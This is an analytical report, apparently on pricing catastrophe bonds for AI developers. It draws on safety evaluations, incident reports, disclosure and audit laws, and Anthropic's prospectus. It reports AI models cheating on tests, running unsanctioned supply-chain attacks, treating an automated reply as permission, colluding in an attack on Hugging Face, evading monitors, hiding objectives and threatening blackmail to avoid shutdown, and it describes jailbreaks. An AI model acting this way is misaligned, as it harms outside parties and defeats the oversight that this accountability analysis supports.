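For a bond that covers agents exceeding their instructions, the cheating may be more informative than the time horizon. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software set-up. The Decoder reports that AISI found cheating in all five models it examined in its own cybersecurity tests, with rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Sol's rate in those tests was 12.6%.

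A falling rate of observed misbehaviour may not mean that models are behaving better. METR was somewhat reassured by Sol's visible misbehaviour because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. An index that rewarded developers for a declining count would reward them whether their models had improved or had learned to hide misbehaviour.

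### Unauthorised actions

AISI's simulated attacks come closest to the kind of event that an AI catastrophe bond might cover. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each with a defined target, and ran each exercise five times. They recorded how often a model went outside the target and tried to deliver malicious code to software that other people depend on. GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did.

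These rates come from scenarios that AISI wrote to bring out this behaviour, so they don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. The exercise was hard, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. AISI also turned off OpenAI's classifiers, the filters that would normally block such activity. On the other hand, some runs ended before the model had got as far as it might have.

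In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, adding one sentence to the instructions to say that anything not listed was out of scope cut the number of attacks from 26 in 50 runs (52%) to 4 in 49 (8%). Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs in these scenarios. It always got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. A company that counted such replies as authorisation would report fewer unauthorised actions than AISI did.

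Chance matters little compared with these effects. With about 500 runs, the sampling error on Astra's 29.2% is roughly ±4 percentage points. It would be about ±9 points even if the five runs of each scenario were so similar that they counted as one.

The results were also stable when AISI reported on the same test again. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives rates of 32% for Astra and 7% for Sol, as well as rates for six other models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had the highest rate, 60%, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both had 0%.

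Those two zeros probably represent different levels of risk. When GPT-5.5 held back, it reasoned mostly about practical obstacles, so it might attack if attacking were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is more encouraging. But Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement came from that suspicion. Astra's score, by contrast, may overstate its tendency to attack. In 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it may have attacked more freely because it thought nothing was real.

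An auditor could tell the two zeros apart only by reading the models' reasoning, which requires the developer to grant access. Questioning the model is a poor substitute. In replays of an earlier incident, Mythos 5 kept attacking in situations where it told the researchers, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person.

OpenAI's own tests put Astra and Sol in the opposite order, and OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, reports that an OpenAI simulation produced 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol. Astra's rate was about 0.06%, roughly 470 times lower than in AISI's test.

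Both rates can be correct, because AISI focused on situations likely to cause trouble and the two tests counted different things. But a developer choosing which rate to disclose would have an obvious incentive to pick the more favourable one, and an investor who saw only that rate could not tell which model was safer.

### Resistance to misuse

AISI measures the strength of safeguards partly by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government release from December 2025, says that this time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. AISI still got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

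Insurers would recognise this kind of measurement because it resembles rating a safe by how long a skilled burglar needs to open it. The rating can become outdated even if the model does not change. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours an expert would have needed are now a less reliable measure of the effort an attacker needs.

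A short audit can also mistake a serious weakness for a harmless one. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, CAISI got past the agent's protections in about half of its attempts.

### Incidents and their dates

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal cybersecurity test broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, supplies most of the timeline:

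- 11–13 July: the agents attack Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the breach.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them.
- 26 August: OpenAI publishes its report, alongside outside reviews by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the attack, or seven from its end, to identify its agents as the likely source. A developer could report either figure as "time to detect" on a disclosure form. Hugging Face had announced the breach four days before OpenAI made the connection, and that gap may worry an investor most. The full account took another 37 days.

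Dating the incident is easier than deciding how to count it. METR's review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. An auditor could count this as one incident or as 700 violations. Nobody outside OpenAI could have produced these figures without access to the agents' messages and reasoning, which METR evidently had. Hugging Face could see only what reached its own systems.

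Help Net Security reports that in the week before 29 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files. His confirmation establishes that the breach happened, but to work out a detection time, an investor would also need the dates when the intrusion occurred, when OpenAI noticed it and when OpenAI told the Australian authorities. To confirm the extent of the breach, an outside reviewer would need both the agent's logs and the portal's.

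In July, models that AISI was testing took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, as its *Incident Report* describes. OpenAI says that two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. It is hard to say whether the events belong on the developers' record or AISI's, because the developers built the models but AISI switched off the cyber classifiers and deliberately gave the agents internet access. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. If such events counted towards a developer's index score, the developer would have a reason to refuse the toughest outside tests.

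The investigation that followed is a reasonable model for access to sensitive records. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts and that a larger group could read redacted ones. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

People without that kind of access have to rely on public reports. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that builds its records from news articles. One entry, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of a product launch that had caused no reported harm. Such a list may help track public incidents, but it will contain few near misses because companies rarely announce them.

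### Records that only the developer holds

A developer might truthfully report that automated monitors check 100% of its agents' activity. This measures coverage, and the monitors could still miss most of what matters. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in an incident at Anthropic. OpenAI acknowledges that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors when testers instructed them to try. Investors would learn more from a detection rate, which an auditor could estimate by planting known violations in the activity and counting how many the monitors caught.

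Internal use matters because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company can buy it. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, so a count limited to released products would have missed it. METR credits OpenAI with extensively monitoring its internal deployments and sharing the incidents it found, but OpenAI decided what to share. A usable metric might be how many hours agents based on unreleased models run each month, with separate totals for those with and without internet access.

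The security of model weights is the hardest of the eight to quantify. A developer with no known thefts may have good security, or it may have missed a theft. An auditor could hire penetration testers and report whether they reached the weights. A detailed public report would help thieves, so investors would probably get only a pass or fail.

### What different levels of audit could confirm

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published in January, sets out the fullest plan for such audits. Its many listed authors include Reti, Weil and Trout, although a note says that being listed does not imply agreement with every claim. The plan covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security failures such as theft of a model, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including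 internal deployments and how it makes safety decisions, because a model that looks safe in isolation can still cause harm in a badly run organisation.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which state how much confidence an audit deserves:

- At AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. They recommend this as the starting point for all frontier AI.
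- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risk across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would take progressively less on trust. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

Auditors would get more access at higher levels. This could include a model's internal workings, its training process, records of how the developer allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Sensitive material might stay on the developer's premises, where only some of the auditors could see it under a strict confidentiality agreement.

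METR's evaluation of Sol is an example of current practice. OpenAI supplied both the final model and a version without guardrails, along with the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary. METR says that this review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It also says that a traditional pre-release test cannot show whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because checking this would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

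AAL-1 would cover most of a bond's technical metrics but few of its operational ones. AAL-2 looks like the lowest level at which an auditor could confirm incident counts, detection times and internal use. Even then, investors would have to allow for the possibility that the developer had deceived the auditor. The developer also decides how much access to give the auditor, unless a law requires more.

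An audit also goes out of date long before a bond matures. Brundage and colleagues say that some conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Disclosures can change quickly too. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and six days later expanded the section on the model's behaviour, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. A three-year bond would need a schedule of repeat audits, a rule for what happens to the coupon when an audit lapses, and an agreed version of each document.

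Brundage and colleagues argue that investors and insurers need reliable ways to verify that a company's promised safeguards exist. They also suggest that insurers help pay for checks on audit quality. This is a good case for using audits to guard against false claims. To set a price, someone must also estimate the probability of loss from the verified facts.

### From a test score to an expected loss

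Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers treat scores from performance evaluations as a stand-in for the missing claims history, then adjust for how a system is built and which safeguards it has. A simple calculation for AISI's attack test might multiply five numbers:

yearly expected loss = N × r × c × h × L

- N is exposure, the number of times a year that agents face a comparable situation, such as a difficult security task with internet access.
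- r is the attack rate in the test.
- c is the real-world rate as a share of the test rate.
- h is the chance that an attack causes a serious loss.
- L is the average size of a serious loss.

Suppose that GPT-6 Astra's developer faces 10,000 such situations a year, that the real-world attack rate is 2% of the 29.2% test rate, that one attack in 1,000 causes a serious loss, and that a serious loss averages $100 million. Only the test rate comes from evidence. These figures imply about 58 attacks a year, one serious loss about every 17 years, and an average yearly loss of $5.8 million. With Sol's 6.3% test rate and the same assumptions, the average yearly loss would be $1.3 million.

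Each of the invented inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The developer could look up the exposure, but outsiders can only guess at it. The real-world rate could defensibly be set anywhere from about 0.2% to 20% of the test rate. In AISI's worst scenarios, adding one sentence reduced attacks to about a sixth of their earlier level, while OpenAI's simulation suggests a rate several hundred times lower than AISI's. There is hardly any evidence on the last two inputs because so few real attacks by AI agents have happened.

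The true yearly loss would be $584 if all four inputs were ten times too high and $58 billion if all four were ten times too low. Independent errors would partly cancel. If each input has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of its central value, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the yearly loss is about $58,000 to $580 million, which is still four orders of magnitude. Running AISI's test thousands more times would barely change that range, because the test rate is already the most precisely known number in the formula.

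Uncertainty also raises the price, because the expected loss is the average over all the possibilities, and the bad ones raise it far above the middle of the range. With these assumptions, the expected loss is about $290 million a year, 50 times the central figure.

Investors in a bond cannot lose more than their principal. A bond that loses all its principal at the first serious loss has about a 6% chance of doing so each year if every input equals its central value. An investor who allows for the uncertainty in exposure, the real-world rate and the chance of a serious loss should use about 20%.

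If an auditor with access to the developer's logs confirms the first two of those inputs, and both equal their central values, the investor's figure falls from 20% to about 11.5%. The fair price of the bond drops by almost half, even though nothing in the disclosure was better than expected. The saving comes from operational records that no outside tester could have produced. The remaining uncertainty is how often an attack becomes a serious loss, which the developer does not know either.

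Even this wide range covers only one route to a catastrophe. It leaves out stolen weights, deliberate misuse and failures nobody has thought to test for. The formula also counts each situation as a separate risk, but around 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face together.

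## Disclosure and audit laws for frontier developers

Most of the records that would narrow an investor's estimate belong to the developer. Three US states and the European Union have passed laws that make the largest developers publish some information about their risks and report some of it to officials. From 2028, Illinois will also require an annual independent audit.

California's SB 53 was the first of the state laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 while objecting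 that it lacked "adequate specificity", and later signed a replacement that follows California's law. Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The three laws are very similar, apart from Illinois' audit provision. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard.

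### Which developers and which disasters

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on *large* frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer that had raised billions of dollars but had little revenue would still have to publish basic facts about its models and report serious incidents, but it would not have to disclose its risk assessments or face the law's fines.

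All three states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

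These thresholds are high for a bond investor. A cyberattack that did $600 million of damage and hurt nobody would fall below them, yet it could wipe out a $500 million bond.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
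| Main duties apply to | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Public | Safety framework, report on each new model | Same | Same, plus redacted audit report | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, in some cases |
| Officials only | Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk | Same | Same | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports |
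| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Independent audit | None | None | Annual | No annual audit, but outside evaluation of most covered models |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Same | Same | Security measures, sensitive commercial information |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

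### What developers must publish

A large developer in any of the three states must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework covers ten topics, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its models internally. With each new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved.

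California's legislature declared in SB 53 that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. The law makes reporting mandatory but lets each developer choose its own thresholds and tests, so the reports are not standardised. OpenAI could probably meet the requirement to summarise its results by citing its own simulation, in which GPT-6 Astra looked far safer than in AISI's test. A rival that reported a test as demanding as AISI's could look more dangerous even if its model were safer. Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, which makes them easier to collect but doesn't make the results comparable.

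The rule on changes is more useful to someone holding a three-year bond. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it relaxed its safeguards after selling the bond, investors might notice, provided the framework was specific enough for the change to show.

A developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. An investor could therefore see that a test result was missing and perhaps ask for it under a confidentiality agreement. The developer initially decides what counts as a trade secret, and none of the three laws provides for routine review of that decision.

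All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, while a lie that halved investors' estimate of the expected loss on a $100 million bond from 2% to 1% could save about $18 million over three years. Investors could also sue for securities fraud, which is likely to be the stronger deterrent. California and Illinois protect employees who work on critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the authorities, which makes detection somewhat more likely.

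### What goes only to officials

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send officials a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. These summaries could be useful to investors, but California, New York and Illinois exempt them from public records laws.

They also exempt reports of critical safety incidents. The laws recognise four kinds:

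- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

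Under these definitions, the theft of a frontier model's weights is not in itself reportable unless someone is hurt as a result. SB 53's whistleblower provisions also cover thefts that lead to property damage, but its reporting duty does not.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may well not have qualified. It apparently injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so only the fourth category could apply. The agents' unsanctioned messages to one another might count as deceiving the developer, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But the episode would also have to demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge that, and it has an obvious incentive to decide that nothing reportable happened.

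The deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. California allows 15 days from discovery. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours from reasonable belief. All three require developers to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

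A shorter deadline lets officials estimate more precisely how quickly a developer detects its own failures. If the Hugging Face attack, which began on 11 July, had become reportable when OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, California's deadline would have been 4 August. An incident report must give the date of the incident but need not give the date of discovery, so an official who received the report on 4 August could conclude only that detection had taken between nine and 24 days. With a 72-hour deadline, the report would have arrived by 23 July and narrowed the range to between nine and 12 days.

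Investors would get neither date. Each state will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If a report lists three incidents, and each was equally likely to have happened at any of five developers, there is a 51% chance that a given developer had none. Investors could use such totals to estimate risk across the industry, but the totals would be little help in pricing one company's bond.

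### The European rules

The EU's AI Act applies to more developers than the state laws do. It has no revenue test, and it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

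The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, supplies the details in its chapter on safety and security. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each covered model. They must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. The deadline for a first incident report is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. The five-day deadline also applies to stolen model weights, even if no one is hurt.

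European officials should therefore learn more than American ones, and they can impose much larger fines, up to $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover. But the Code asks signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it lets them remove sensitive commercial information. An investor may well learn less from the European rules than from California's weaker ones.

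### Illinois' annual audit

Illinois lawmakers approved the audit requirement by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The local news outlet Rewind 93.5 reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that legislators amended the bill before the final votes to address concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications, the audit's contents and the protection of proprietary information.

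The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. This duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

The auditor must be demonstrably competent, have experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety, and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no state body has to approve the choice. Illinois did not adopt anything like Papyshev and colleagues' suggestion that a neutral party assign auditors. The Illinois General Assembly also did not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a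 large consulting contract would disqualify an auditor.

Auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. But the developer can require them to read documents on its premises, forbid copying and note-taking, and bind them to confidentiality. This is more access than METR had when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, and it extends to the company's internal controls. In that respect, the audit resembles the second of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels.

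The audit tests compliance only with the part of the act that covers frameworks, model reports, internal-use summaries, truthful statements and redactions. The duty to report incidents to officials is in a different part, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every incident on time. The auditor would still have to examine how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, but only against the commitments in the developer's framework.

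This could mislead an investor who reads only the auditor's conclusion. Suppose one developer promises to monitor its agents "where practicable" and checks 60% of their activity, while another promises to check 99% and checks 97%. The first has arguably complied, but the second may have to explain a material deviation even though its monitoring is far better. If investors demanded higher returns on bonds linked to developers with audit deviations, developers would have a reason to promise less.

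The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to implement them;
- the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest;
- the method used and the nature of the information reviewed;
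- the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The state emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and if they request access to the report, the developer may still apply the permitted redactions. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who sees the full evidence. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first public reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

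The assessment of internal controls is probably the most useful part of the audit for pricing. It could reveal that a developer has no reliable system for recording near misses, which would be a good reason to distrust a low count. The act does not require the auditor to estimate a probability of loss.

A federal law could eventually replace the Illinois audit, but only if it required audits at least as strict. The software company Airia describes a proposed "Great American AI Act" under which state-licensed organisations would audit large developers twice a year, but says the audit specifications remain largely undefined.

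### Approved auditors in California

California has addressed who is fit to audit AI but has not required anyone to undergo an audit. Governor Newsom signed two bills on the subject on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

The other bill, SB 813, creates a category of auditors called independent verification organisations. The final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating them. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess an AI system's risks, employ people with enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of the assessed company's control. It must also set procedures for suspending organisations that, for example, misrepresent their qualifications or suffer cybersecurity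 lapses. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary, and under the final text no developer has to hire one of these organisations.

Under an earlier version of SB 813, if an approved body had certified a system, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The enacted version offers developers much less, since it treats an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive. The presumption would have encouraged certification, but it would also have reduced the claims a certified developer expected to face, and therefore its need for a bond.

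California's designations could make up for Illinois' lack of an approval process. Bond investors could insist that the developer choose a designated organisation for its Illinois audit. The organisation's annual report to the state would have to summarise its standards and methods and disclose relevant changes in its funding. However, California's criteria are due on the day Illinois' audit duty begins, so developers may have to choose their first auditors before California has designated any.

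### What an investor would still lack

The eight measurements that investors would probably want compare poorly with what the state laws require.

| Measurement | Public | Officials only | Not specifically required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Summary of the developer's assessments and results | Nothing further | A common test or scoring rule |
| Resistance of safeguards to misuse | Description of safeguards | Nothing further | Time or skill needed to defeat them |
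| Rate of unauthorised action | Only if part of the developer's risk assessment | Only if part of an internal-use assessment | A rate in tests or real use |
| Incidents and near misses | Anonymised annual information | Reports of critical incidents | Near misses and smaller incidents |
| Time to detect and report | Nothing | Incident date and report date | Date of detection |
| Security of model weights | Description of practices | Thefts that lead to injury | Penetration test results, other thefts |
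| Monitoring coverage | Only if the framework describes it | Only if part of an internal-use assessment | Coverage or detection rate |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Description of how the developer manages the risk | Summaries of risk assessments | Hours of use, level of internet access |

The last column contains most of the numbers an investor could use in a calculation. No state law specifically requires a developer to tell anyone how often its agents face risky situations or how often they misbehave in real use. Those two figures almost halved the bond's fair price in the worked example based on AISI's attack test.

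Investors might get more information by asking the developer. The exemptions from public records laws restrict what the public can obtain from government agencies, but they don't forbid a developer from sharing its own reports. A bond contract could require the developer to give investors its incident reports, internal-use summaries and full audit report under a confidentiality agreement. The developer would already have had to produce these documents, so sharing them would add little burden beyond the loss of secrecy. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk should also cover what the developer tells bond investors.

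New York could require more disclosure without passing another law. The office that administers the RAISE Act can adopt rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information gathered after critical safety incidents. For example, it could consider requiring developers to publish detection dates or count near misses in a standard way. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates insurers, so its staff would have colleagues who know what information insurers need to set prices.

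### Registration without insurance

SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and SB 813 do not require frontier developers to carry insurance or sell catastrophe bonds. They also set no minimum amount of cover and include no test of whether a developer could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

New York and Illinois have a registration system that lawmakers could build on. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company's offices, contacts and major owners. To create the licence condition that Reti and Weil propose, lawmakers could add proof of cover to this filing, but they would need a stronger penalty to enforce it. The current fine for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, far less than the $10 million or so a year that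 Reti and Weil expect each developer to pay for a bond.

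## Anthropic's prospectus and the private market for AI insurance

State disclosure laws apply to large developers whether or not they raise money. Anthropic also had to describe its risks to investors when it sold shares to the public in 2026. It confidentially submitted a draft registration statement on 1 June, published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and added missing financial figures on 2 November. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion and a private placement raised another $26 billion.

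Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check* reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June. OpenAI does not plan to list until next year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. It does not appear to have filed publicly yet, so investors have no OpenAI prospectus to compare with Anthropic's.

### Warnings and measurements

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Some of the warnings describe past incidents, including models getting around network restrictions and granting themselves permissions they did not have, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that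 Anthropic also warns that models could resist being shut down or use blackmail to stay in operation.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives. Anthropic says that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result". Though less dramatic than others, this warning may be the most important one for pricing a three-year bond, because an investor who relied on today's test results would be relying on methods that the sponsor itself says may become less effective.

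These quoted warnings include no rates, so an investor can tell that models sometimes break out of their restrictions, but not whether this happens once in a hundred tasks or once in a million. The prospectus contains some detail about misuse. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic cites a September 2025 incident in which it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool to try to infiltrate roughly 30 targets, with a few successes. These figures cover only one campaign and depend on what Anthropic was able to detect.

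Anthropic has published a more useful figure outside the prospectus. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. That is about two per 100,000 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 6.

The estimated incident rate depends more on which runs are counted than on sampling error. All three incidents involved the test environment of Irregular, the private testing firm. If only 3,000 of the 141,006 runs had used that environment, the rate there would be one in 1,000, compared with one in 47,000 across all runs. A bond investor would want both figures and a description of how the affected environment differed from the others.

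The financial parts of the prospectus are far more exact. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September. It had also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, the table of these commitments was blank in the first confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the October filing. Anthropic filled it in on 2 November.

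Securities rules also set an expiry date for financial figures. National Law Review explains that Anthropic's June accounts would generally have become stale on 13 November, so the company needed September figures to go ahead after that date. The rules set no similar date for safety tests and provide no standard table for unauthorised actions or detection times. The audit requirement covers a company's annual accounts but not its description of how its models behave. The front page of the prospectus carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

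Companies also have a legal reason to warn broadly, because shareholders who were warned about a risk find it harder to sue over it later. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. A frightening warning is therefore weak evidence that the harm is likely. Readers also disagree about how frightening Anthropic's warning is. Many journalists treated its reference to existential risk as extraordinary, while the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company played the danger down.

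Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. This estimate is of little use for pricing a bond. The yearly risk it implies depends on the period it covers, and would be about 1% to 2.8% over ten years but about 0.4% to 1% over 30. The estimate also concerns AI in general, whereas a bond would cover smaller disasters caused by one developer or a few.

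Anthropic warns that insurers may lack sufficient "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic incident. More capital would increase insurers' capacity, and disclosure might help them develop the expertise.

### Why the share price is a poor guide to catastrophe risk

Thousands of investors now trade Anthropic's shares every day, and each could factor the risk of a catastrophe into the price they will pay. But shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a developer's shares are worth $1 trillion, a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, and the developer pays for the damage until it has nothing left.

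| Damage from the catastrophe | Shareholders' loss | Shareholders' expected loss per year | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $500 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| $10 trillion | $1 trillion | $20 billion | $200 billion |

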